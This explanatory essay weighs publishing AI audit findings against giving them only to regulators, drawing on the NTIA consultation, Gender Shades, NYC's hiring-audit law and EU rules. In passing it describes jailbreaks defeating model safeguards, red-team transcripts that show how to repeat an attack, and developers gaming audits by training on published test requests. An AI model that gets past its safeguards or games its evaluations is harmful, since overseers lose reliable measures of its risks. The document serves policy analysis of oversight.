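# Should AI audit findings be published or disclosed only to regulators?

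## What an AI audit finds, and the arguments over who should see it

An AI audit checks an AI system, or the company behind it, against stated criteria and ends in a report. The criteria may come from a law, a technical standard, a contract or the company's own promises. Some audits are narrow and statistical, such as those comparing how often hiring software passes men and women, or applicants of different races. Other auditors test whether frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, will help a user do something dangerous.

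Someone then has to decide who may read the report. Public-interest groups have mostly wanted it published, so that people outside the company can hold the company to account. Companies have mostly answered that publication gives away trade secrets, helps attackers and encourages people to game the tests. There are several options between full secrecy and full publication, and in much of the disagreement the two sides are talking about different parts of the same report.

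### The parts of a finding and its possible readers

The *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration's Request for Comment* (2023) from Data & Society, a nonprofit research institute, describes an audit as a study of whether a system functions as it should, measured against a developer's claim, an independent standard, a contract or terms that researchers set. An evaluation is a narrower test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and it may form part of an audit. An impact assessment is a company's own written account of a system's risks and what the company does about them. Companies made some of their arguments about impact assessments, and those arguments apply only partly to outside audits.

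An audit finding is whatever an audit or evaluation reports. Suppose an outside auditor sends a model 100 requests for help with something dangerous, and the model gives dangerous help in 30 cases, though its developer had promised no more than 5. The finding has four parts.

| Part | In the example | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The model breaks the developer's promise | Avoid the product, complain, demand a fix |
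| Evidence | The count of 30 in 100, the transcripts, the grade for each answer | Check that the verdict follows |
| Method | How the auditor chose the requests, what access the auditor had, what counted as "dangerous" | Repeat the test, or judge whether it was hard enough |
| Misusable detail | The exact wording that worked, and the model's answers | Repeat the attack |

A transcript of a request that got past a model's safeguards is the best evidence that the model failed, but it also shows readers how to get the same result. If the auditor removes those details, outsiders lose some of what they need to check the auditor's count of failures.

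The narrowest option is to show an audit finding only to the company. Under government-only disclosure, a public authority also receives the finding and must or may keep it confidential. A redacted report, with some parts removed, goes to a wider audience, and full publication lets anyone read the whole report. Tiered disclosure gives different readers different amounts of the same report. For example, under the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, a bill in the US Congress, companies would have kept their full impact assessments out of public view and sent summaries to the Federal Trade Commission, which would have put part of each summary in a central repository.

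### The 2023 consultation

Both sides set out their reasons at length in 2023, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for them. The NTIA is part of the US Commerce Department and advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. On April 13, it issued its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023), which contained 34 questions. In Question 23, the agency asked how companies and auditors should communicate audit results to different audiences.

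NTIA (2023) counted roughly 1,447 written comments. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) attributes about 1,250 of them to individuals, nearly half of whom were alarmed about generative AI and copyright. The debate over audits came largely from the 175 or so organizations that wrote in. Industry made up about 48% of that group, advocacy nonprofits 37%, and universities and other research bodies 15%. Several trade associations conflated the question of whether the law should require outside audits with the question of who should read the results, although an objection to letting an auditor in is not always a reason against publishing the findings.

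### The case for publication

The public-interest case for publishing audits starts with the people affected by AI-assisted decisions. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2023), a civil liberties group, observed that a rejected job applicant may never learn the basis for the decision, how similar candidates fared or whether software was involved. A benefits recipient may learn only that the monthly payment has shrunk. People who cannot tell that an AI system harmed them cannot seek redress. CDT listed public audits as one source of the missing information and noted that transparency also helps determine who is liable. Data & Society went further, arguing that people can act on their rights only if the results of pre-release testing are public.

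A company can fairly reply that an audit reports averages, so it may show that a tool passes fewer women than men without telling any one woman why it rejected her. Data & Society partly conceded this when it called audits a largely technical exercise that lacks the further information people need for democratic decisions. An applicant first needs notice that an employer used AI, which CDT also put first in its summary. Group results still give a lawyer or a journalist a reason to investigate, and the verdict and main counts are usually enough for that.

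Companies also have an obvious motive to withhold bad results. Data & Society warned that without a commitment to public access at the outset, a company may withhold assessments that cast it in a bad light, and that if enough are withheld, the public cannot protect its interests. The warning is plausible, but it does not by itself justify publication, because requiring companies to file every report with a regulator would also keep them from hiding results, at least from the regulator. The case for publication also needs an argument that disclosure to regulators is not enough.

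Data & Society argued that when only the agency and the developer are involved, the agency runs a high risk of depending entirely on the developer to define and measure harm. In the invented example, a developer who writes the definition of "dangerous help" can reduce the number of failures counted from 60 to 30, and an agency without its own testers would not notice. Goodman also found that some agencies overseeing a sector lacked the expertise to set accountability measures for AI.

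Regulators who lack expertise could hire it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research center in Washington, itself asked for public money for independent auditors and expert technologists in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2023). But new staff would not prevent capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. If the finding is public, outsiders can at least see that the agency had it and did nothing. Publication also has limits, because it gives nobody the power to fine a company or demand its records, and a published report still uses the developer's definitions. Data & Society has a good answer to this last point, which is that even a narrow evaluation, once public, gives outsiders grounds to dispute whether the company tested thoroughly. That works only if the method is published along with the verdict.

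Auditors can also be too lenient. Data & Society expected even formally independent auditors to soften their conclusions because they would depend on a good reputation with industry or industry-friendly regulators. In a passage Goodman quotes, CDT similarly worried that companies may be reluctant to hire auditors who do rigorous work. If reports were public, rival auditors and academics could compare them and expose the lenient ones. BSA, the software industry's trade association, shared the concern about leniency. Its *Comments on the National Information and Telecommunications Administration AI Accountability Policy* pointed out that without common standards, a company can pick the auditor with the most favorable criteria, methods and scope. BSA took this as a reason not to require outside audits yet. It is an equally good reason to publish audit methods, so that others can see the choices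 a lenient auditor made.

Still, publishing a report does not change who pays the auditor. Data & Society itself proposed addressing conflicts of interest through other sources of funding and pooled resources. A government could adopt both while keeping every report confidential.

The remaining premise is that companies will build better systems if outsiders can read about the bad ones. Data & Society drew a comparison with environmental impact statements, which agencies must by law publish and open to comment. EPIC wanted businesses to disclose yearly audits of accuracy, bias and disparate impact (a worse outcome for one group, whatever the intent), and expected this requirement to limit automated decisions to cases where they are necessary and appropriate. The prediction fails if nobody reads the reports or readers cannot act on them. Whether it holds is an empirical question, which the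 record under New York City's Local Law 144 and the European Union's Digital Services Act can help answer.

Some public-interest groups doubted how much audits can achieve, though that is different from wanting the results kept secret. In an August 2023 framework quoted by Goodman, EPIC, the AI Now Institute and Accountable Tech warned that rules based mainly on auditing tend to strengthen the largest companies and weaken enforcement. Consumer Reports told the NTIA that regulators should not rely only on mechanisms like auditing and should ban some technologies outright.

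### The case for keeping findings back

BSA complained that outside audits often require a company to hand over confidential business information. TechNet (2023), a network of technology executives, listed trade-secret theft among the dangers of requiring independent audits before the market for them matures. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) wanted industry and researchers to work out together what third parties should not receive, to protect proprietary information.

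All three were talking mainly about what the auditor sees. Most of a finding can be made public without revealing much. A competitor learns nothing about a model's architecture or training data from the fact that it gave dangerous help in 30 of 100 trials. The objection is stronger for the method and the evidence, because an auditor with deep access may have to describe internal safeguards to explain the test. Even there, secrecy has a drawback. Data & Society noted that trade-secret protection makes it hard for victims to prove in court that an AI system harmed them.

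**Security.** TechNet named national security threats alongside trade-secret theft, and BSA said that giving an auditor access to a system can create security concerns. The law firm DLA Piper argued more generally, in a comment that Goodman quotes, that a more transparent model is easier for bad actors to manipulate.

The public interest does not require publishing misusable details such as working attack prompts, so these can be redacted and the rest published. A company can object that the verdict alone also helps attackers. An attacker who learns that a model fails in a particular area knows where to start, and that knowledge stays useful until the developer fixes the fault. This is a good argument for delaying publication but a weaker one for permanent secrecy, because customers most need to know about the faults that a developer never fixes. The leading frontier developers had accepted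 something close to this by July 2023. In voluntary commitments to the White House, they promised to publish reports on significant new models, including safety evaluations, except for dangerous-capability results that it would be irresponsible to disclose. The commitments do not specify who decides what is irresponsible.

**Gaming.** Someone who knows how a system works, or how it is tested, can try to get around it. In a comment Goodman quotes, Mastercard wanted transparency balanced against the need to avoid encouraging criminals to get around AI-powered fraud detection. Developers can also game an audit. If an auditor publishes the 100 requests, a developer can train its next model to refuse those 100, and that model can pass the next audit without being any safer.

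The concern about gaming applies only to the test requests, one part of the audit's method. An auditor can describe how the requests were chosen, show a few retired examples and keep the live set private, or write new requests each year. Keeping the report from the public also does little to stop a developer from gaming the test, since the developer is normally the first to read it. To prevent this, the auditor would have to keep the requests from the company, whoever else reads the results.

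**Misreading.** TechNet feared inaccurate audit reports, and BSA expected audit quality to vary widely and auditors to use different benchmarks. Local Law 144 makes employers post the results of bias audits, and BSA argued that applicants might avoid companies with low selection rates, making those workforces less diverse.

This could easily happen with the invented finding. A headline would say that the model "fails three times in ten". If the 100 requests were a random sample from some larger set, the true failure rate for that set could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 40%. If the auditor picked the hardest requests known, the figure doesn't measure how often an ordinary user gets dangerous help. EPIC shared some of the concern and cautioned against quality certificates because consumers may think they mean a system has no risk.

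But a verdict published alone is easier to misread than one published with its method, so the worry about misreading is partly a reason to publish more. BSA's example can also support publication, since an applicant who avoids an employer whose software passes few people like her may have read the numbers correctly. The Chamber preferred "AI Service Cards" that an average person could understand, covering the type of data, the purpose of the system and the company's own safeguards, but not test results. In its answer to Question 23, the Chamber asked for flexible reporting suited to each sector and did not address whether audit results should be public.

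**Candor.** The companies' most interesting argument is that disclosure makes them less candid. Redaction does not answer it, because the argument applies to the verdict itself. BSA held that companies examine themselves most rigorously when the results stay internal, and that public disclosure would "result in less thorough examinations that do not surface as many issues." Staff who expect outsiders to read a document write it defensively and look less hard for problems they would have to report. BSA first made this argument about impact assessments, then extended it to outside audits. It objected to routine disclosure to regulators as well as to publication. It proposed that companies certify for themselves that they had done an assessment, and that regulators could ask for the document during an investigation. If BSA is right, disclosing findings only to regulators has much the same defect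 as publishing them.

The best reply to BSA distinguishes a company's self-assessment from an outside audit. A company that assesses itself decides how hard to look, and might run 20 easy requests where an auditor would run 100 difficult ones. In an outside audit, the auditor makes that choice, so the company's reluctance does less damage, although its staff still control access and can volunteer little. Self-assessments would not be fully confidential under BSA's own scheme either, because an investigator could demand them later, and careful employees will write with that investigator in mind. BSA described the incentives but gave no example of a company that looked less hard because it had to publish, so its argument is plausible but unproven.

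The companies disagreed about how far disclosure should go. BSA wanted assessments to stay inside the company but called for a federal law requiring them for high-risk uses. According to Goodman's notes, Anthropic favored mandatory adversarial testing before release and confidential reports to regulators about large training runs. Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, wanted certain disclosures to go to the businesses that build on a model and to the relevant agency, but not to the general public. PwC, which sells assurance and so stands to benefit, recommended that companies disclose any third-party assurance they had obtained or say that they had none.

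### What the NTIA concluded

The agency's March 2024 report accepted parts of both positions. Goodman's general rule was that some information about AI systems should go to the public, while sensitive material might go only to groups trusted to protect it, including government. She wanted disclosures at several levels of detail so that both lay readers and research experts could use them. She also thought that standard, regular disclosure serves accountability better than disclosure at a company's discretion, but that disclosure alone does not make anyone accountable.

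The NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024) makes eight recommendations, which are more cautious than either camp's comments. It recommends that information about a system's performance, limitations and testing reach "relevant audiences, including in some cases to the public", through formats such as model cards (short standard summaries of a model). That recommendation does not specifically call for publishing audit reports in full. The report also recommends that federal agencies require independent evaluations of high-risk systems "as needed", and that researchers, evaluators and regulators have appropriate access to AI systems and their components, within limits that protect intellectual property, privacy, security and safety. These limits on examining a system do not by themselves determine who may read the findings.

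The NTIA said only that the government's cross-sector work "could include" keeping a national registry of audits, along with registries of high-risk deployments and of incidents. Its recommendations were not binding because the NTIA is not a regulator, as the Center for Growth and Opportunity (CGO, 2023) had pointed out during the consultation. Several of the recommendations also relied on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

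## Whether publishing findings changes what companies do

The case for publication depends on the prediction that companies will fix a fault once outsiders can read about it. In the best-known test of that prediction, researchers publicly named three companies that made face-analysis software and then checked whether the companies' products improved.

### Face-analysis products after Gender Shades

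In 2017, the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++, could tell from a photograph whether a person was a man or a woman. They built a test set from photographs of parliamentarians, with a far better balance of sexes and skin tones than the usual collections. When the study, Gender Shades, came out in February 2018, MIT News reported that no product's error rate for light-skinned men exceeded 0.8%, but that for darker-skinned women one product was wrong more than 20% of the time and the other two more than 34%.

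*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the Gender Shades test in August 2018, adding Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos. All three companies in the original audit had released new versions of their systems within seven months of it.

| Company | Named in Gender Shades | Error on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Same test, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
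| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

The named companies improved most on the group they had served worst in the audit. They had little chance to train on the test photographs, because the researchers had not shared them with any company.

Still, the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of publicity. Nobody measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their products may have improved just as quickly from a worse start. Buolamwini and Gebru did not pick the three companies at random, and any of them may have had a better version on the way before hearing of the audit. The companies also received the paper privately in December 2017, with the other companies' names removed and a public release to follow. IBM's new version came out 66 days later, only about two weeks after the first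 newspaper coverage, so IBM had probably begun the work while the findings were still private. If so, some of the improvement that people credit to publication came from the prospect of it. A private report with no planned release might have had less effect, but nobody tested that.

The published method also gave outsiders a way to judge between the audit's figures and a company's own. IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, compared with the 17% that Raji and Buolamwini measured. IBM had counted only the guesses in which its software was at least 99% confident.

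The improvement was narrow, however. *Saving Face* (2020) later found that the gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups was only 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon, which had also faced a public audit by then. The gap was 19.1 points for Clarifai, another vendor. But Microsoft and Amazon still had large gaps on other face-analysis tasks, and *Saving Face* suggested that public audits may lead companies to fix only the tasks that auditors publicly test. This would be a milder form of the gaming that companies warned about in 2023, since performance on the tested tasks does improve.

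### Frontier developers and outside evaluations

Evidence about frontier models is less encouraging. In November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors published the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which covers 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations released between March 2023 and August 2026. The researchers extracted 1,120 findings and kept the 211 that were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might point to a safety hazard under the developers' published safety frameworks.

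Of the 211 findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate response publicly documented by the company. A response counted only if it was a concrete step, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, that the company explicitly linked to the finding. Governments and other policy bodies took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

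A developer that quietly patches a weakness and never mentions the evaluator counts as not having responded, so the 86% doesn't measure how many faults went unfixed. Developers have reasons to keep quiet, since an announcement can draw attention to the weakness and to their failure to find it first. Raji and Buolamwini avoided this problem by testing the products again. The Belfer Center researchers relied on what companies wrote, which is better evidence of whether the public can see a response than of whether there was one.

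Even if most of the 154 faults were fixed, customers and regulators cannot tell which ones, which is a poor result for anyone who expects publication alone to produce accountability. The study had no comparison group of confidential evaluations, so it gives no reason to think that secrecy works better. The study recommends formal duties to respond, fix and verify, modeled on those in sectors such as food, drugs and finance.

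### Permission to test

Gender Shades did not need any company's cooperation. The researchers used each service as a paying software developer would, sent it photographs and counted the errors. A chatbot's safety is harder to test this way because the company's rules often forbid the requests most likely to expose a fault.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading companies' terms of service prohibit independent research into most sensitive flaws. For example, according to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, company policies do not allow a researcher to "jailbreak" ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (get around their safeguards) to look for threats to national security. Companies can sue people who break the terms of service or close their accounts. Some researchers working in good faith had already lost accounts without warning,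 explanation or a chance to appeal.

These rules affect what researchers publish as well as what they test. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who are unsure whether they may release a finding, the method or the working prompts, so they delay release or share the results only with close contacts. Others choose milder problems to study. These accounts come from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

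Under the proposal, companies would make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbor, is not to sue over good-faith research that follows the company's published rules for reporting flaws. The second, a technical safe harbor, is not to suspend researchers' accounts for that work. Software security has a similar precedent. In 2022, the US Justice Department said that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for similar protection for AI evaluation.

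Companies can reasonably worry that attackers will pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let trusted universities or nonprofits decide who gets a protected account, or else give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. Either option leaves ordinary misuse rules in place. But vetting would shift some of the gatekeeping to those institutions, and a good unaffiliated tester might still be shut out. An appeal would help that tester only after the company had suspended the account.

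Leading developers have meanwhile expanded testing by invitation. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to check safety claims and guard against blind spots. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were working more with outside evaluators, amid questions about the state of the science and the field's independence. Invitations can give evaluators much deeper access than customers have, but they do not meet the 2024 request to protect people the company did not choose. Longpre and colleagues had already judged company access programs an inadequate substitute, partly because companies can favor researchers who share their values.

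### New York City's hiring audits

A law can require both the audit and its publication, so neither depends on a willing company or a determined researcher. New York City's *Local Law 144* (2021), in effect since July 2023, does this for software that makes or substantially assists hiring and promotion decisions. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check its results every year for differences by sex and by race or ethnicity, post a summary of this bias audit on the employer's website, and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

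The main statistic is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the software selects 400 of the men and 300 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.75 has met the posting requirement and may keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

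Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), tested whether applicants could find audit results. In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Only 18 had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so other parts of the job market may differ.

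A missing report does not prove a violation. The employer may use no such software, or may have decided the law does not cover its software. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions. So two employers can use the same product and have different duties, depending on how each describes its decisions. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell how many of the employers without reports were required to publish one.

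Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for audits of tools covered by the law and then declined to post them. Interviewees also thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths rule, yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios for two groups, though nobody outside the company knows why.

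Withholding a bad result can make financial sense. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. A low ratio on the company's website gives the other side's lawyers initial evidence. This partly supports the industry argument that disclosure discourages candor, but here companies had already commissioned the audits and then avoided posting them.

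Some employers published unfavorable results. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 audits posted by November 2024 and found that 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the much lower figure from Wright and colleagues, because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to count toward the 53%. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

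The audits they did find were often hard to interpret because 83% of them were missing the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose the example above also included 200 applicants of unknown sex, and the men's selection rate stayed at 40%. If all 200 were women whom the software rejected, the women's rate would be 300 out of 1,200, or 25%, and the ratio would fall to about 0.63. If all 200 were women whom it passed, the ratio would be about 1.04. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, which they acknowledge is unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the share fell to 28%.

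Other audits had little to do with actual hiring. Some auditors tested the software on invented applicants, and in at least one audit a random-number generator produced the scores. Employers could also rely on results pooled from many companies, often without saying how much of the data was their own. Gerchick and colleagues could not tell whether the tools were becoming fairer, because some employers replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address and few reports identified the software version. The researchers recommended a central public archive and a standard format.

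Enforcement was weak as well. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations. When they made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", and the city agreed to carry out most of the recommendations.

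New York is a poor test of what publication does, because employers published so little. It shows how a publication duty can fail when each company decides whether the duty applies and nobody checks. The Comptroller's review also offers some support for the argument that regulators need outside scrutiny. The city had access to the same posted audits but missed most of the problems, and another public body had to point this out.

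### Platform audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act closes several of these gaps. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission publicly lists the services it has designated, so a company cannot quietly decide that the duty to publish does not apply to it. The audits cover far more than AI, but they do cover how a service manages risks from its recommendation algorithms.

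Under Article 37, each designated service must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative one. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the auditor must recommend specific measures, and the company has one month to adopt a report on how it will carry them out. If it rejects a recommendation, it must explain why and describe any other steps it has taken. This is close to the duty to respond that the Belfer Center paper proposes for frontier developers.

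Article 42 requires the company to send the audit and its reply to the Commission and its national regulator without undue delay, and to publish both within three months of receiving the audit. The company may remove information from the public version if publishing it might reveal confidential information, create significant weaknesses in the service's security, undermine public security or harm users. Regulators still receive the complete report, with a statement of the reasons for each removal. The public has no right to that statement under Article 42, so outside readers who suspect that a company has removed too much depend on the regulator to object.

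The first reports came out in late 2024. Auditors gave adverse or qualified opinions on 18 of the 19 services, which suggests that auditors will criticize the companies that pay them, at least when the law sets the duties and requires publication. The count is weaker evidence of how serious the faults were, because under the Commission's auditing rules, failing a single obligation makes the overall opinion negative, even if the breach is narrow.

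Enforcement is difficult to trace to these reports. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against the social network X in December 2025, concerned its blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The Commission had opened that case in December 2023 and issued its preliminary findings in July 2024, months before the first audits became public.

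## Giving findings to government alone

Under the Digital Services Act, regulators receive the whole audit and the public receives most of it. Other rules require disclosure only to regulators. This spares the company the risks of publication, but everyone else has to trust the regulators to act for them.

Giving audit findings to government alone means trusting that the authority will receive them, employ people who can understand them, and be willing to act on them. The arrangement also has to last through changes of government. In the United States, the first large attempt ended with a change of president.

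### Executive Order 14110

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, directing the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models" (roughly, large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health). Until the department wrote its own technical definition, the requirement applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models that learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA.

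A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. By that estimate, a model with one trillion parameters would cross the main threshold at about 17 trillion tokens, since 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 is roughly 10^26. Few models, if any, were that large in 2023.

Companies had to report their training plans, their security measures and who held the model's weights (the files that contain its parameters). They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful, and how the companies had responded to those results. The order did not require an outside audit, so officials would mostly have seen tests the companies had designed and run themselves.

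Congress had not passed a law requiring these reports, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War statute that lets the president collect information from industry for national defense. If a company asks for confidential treatment, the act bars officials from publishing the company's submission unless the president finds that withholding it would harm the national defense. Critics argued that Congress had meant this power for surveys of industrial capacity, and that the order stretched it to cover software safety.

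The Commerce Department began collecting information in early 2024, and that September it proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. This ended the instruction to collect safety results but left the Defense Production Act in place, so a later president could try again.

A publication duty in the same order would have ended on the same day, so the order's short duration is mainly a reason to put such duties in legislation. But anything companies had already published would still be available. Because the reports were confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether officials found anything worrying in them or acted on it.

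### Colorado's impact assessments

Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024 that covered software playing a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a home or a loan. A business using such software would have had to write an impact assessment every year, and again within 90 days of a major change to the software. The assessment would have had to describe the software's purpose and data, how the business measured its performance, any foreseeable risk of discrimination, and the steps taken to reduce that risk.

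Businesses had to keep these assessments but did not have to file them routinely. The state attorney general could demand a copy, which the business had to provide within 90 days. The act exempted the documents from Colorado's public-records law. Under the act, handing over a document also did not waive attorney-client privilege, so a business could give the attorney general a lawyer's analysis and keep the right to withhold it from someone who sued.

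This is close to what BSA, the software trade association, had asked for in 2023. A company could write down that its software rejected too many older applicants without disclosing this to competitors or plaintiffs' lawyers. The attorney general's staff would not have to read thousands of routine documents, but they would have to know which ones to ask for, and outsiders who couldn't read the assessments would be unable to point out the suspicious ones. Other parts of the act would have helped a little by requiring businesses to give people reasons for an unfavorable decision, which could prompt complaints, and to tell the attorney general if they discovered that a system had discriminated.

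Colorado never found out how well this would work. Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 act despite expressing "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), and in 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) confirms that the 2024 act will never take effect, and that the new law drops both the impact assessments and the duty to take reasonable care against discrimination.

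The replacement law requires notices, documentation and some consumer rights when automated tools "materially influence" an important decision. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* adds that only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it. The attorney general will still be able to request records, but businesses no longer have to write the assessment that would have been most useful. The same governor signed both laws, so in Colorado the arrangement failed without a change of government.

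### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is harder to undo, because changing it requires the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the act to protect the confidentiality of the information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code, and to protect inspections, audits and national security. They may request only what they strictly need, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The article still allows authorities to share information with each other and issue warnings.

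Article 78 restricts officials and does not stop a company from publishing its own results. For frontier models, the Code of Practice, which the Commission released in July 2025, contains most of the details of what companies send and publish. Signing is voluntary and gives a developer a recognized way to show that it meets the act's requirements. Most leading American developers signed at least the safety chapter, but Meta refused.

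| Document | What the AI Office receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (how the developer assesses and limits severe risks) | The full text | A summary, where necessary to assess or reduce those risks |
| Model report | Test results, samples of inputs and outputs, and the reasons for releasing the model | A summary of results and safeguards, on the same condition |
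| Reports by outside evaluators | Any available, within existing confidentiality terms | No duty on the developer to publish |
| Serious incident reports | What happened and how the developer responded | No duty to publish |

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The developer may remove sensitive commercial information from the public summaries, along with anything whose publication would weaken its safeguards. The developer need not publish a model report if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed under the code. The developer also initially decides whether a summary is "necessary". Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, a platform must publish its audit every year, whether or not it thinks the public needs it.

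Civil-society groups objected to the timing as well as the secrecy. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, complained in 2025 that the AI Office would get crucial information only once a model was on the market. Under the code, the model report is due by the time of release, or sometimes shortly after, so officials may have no chance to study it beforehand.

Another objection is that officials may not understand the findings they receive. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the code leaves developers to define what is relevant, so important judgments look like technical facts. One of her examples comes from OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a request in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success because it assumed the model was able but unwilling to comply.

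Counting refusals as successes is a cautious choice, but it can change a result a great deal. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30. Its score is 70% if refusals count as successes and 40% if they count as failures. An official comparing two developers' reports would need to know which rule each had used. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where developers make such choices, and require developers to explain each choice. She could criticize OpenAI's rule because OpenAI had disclosed it. If the report had gone only to the AI Office, the office would have had to notice the problem itself.

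Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents under Article 91, run its own evaluations under Article 92, ask for corrective measures under Article 93, and fine developers. If it has the staff to use these powers, it depends less on what companies choose to send. The findings still do not become public, because the confidentiality rules in Article 78 also cover what the Commission obtains through its own investigations. Four months is too short to judge how willing the Commission will be to act.

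### Whether government testers should publish

Some governments also test models themselves. A government tester can choose its own questions and definitions, which removes one objection to relying on company reports. It then has to decide whether to publish the results.

In late 2024, the first American and British institutes published joint reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which they had tested before release for skills such as biology, hacking and software development. On 40 public cybersecurity challenges, o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best earlier model in the comparison. The Sonnet report also found that publicly known jailbreaks defeated the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. Because those jailbreaks were already public, reporting this weakness didn't give readers a new way to exploit it.

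The American institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarizing a Wall Street Journal story, reports that Trump administration officials told CAISI in June 2026 to pause its public reports while they carried out a new executive order on AI. The pause came amid concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. There was also a dispute over responsibilities, since some officials thought the executive order gave CAISI's existing work to a new group. CAISI was expected to keep testing for the government.

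The security argument is strongest for a model that few people can use yet, because an attacker might learn from a detailed report which capabilities are worth stealing or imitating. It is weaker once the developer has released the model and published its own test results, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. Attackers can then already read about the model's abilities, so delaying the audit findings mainly deprives the public of an independent assessment.

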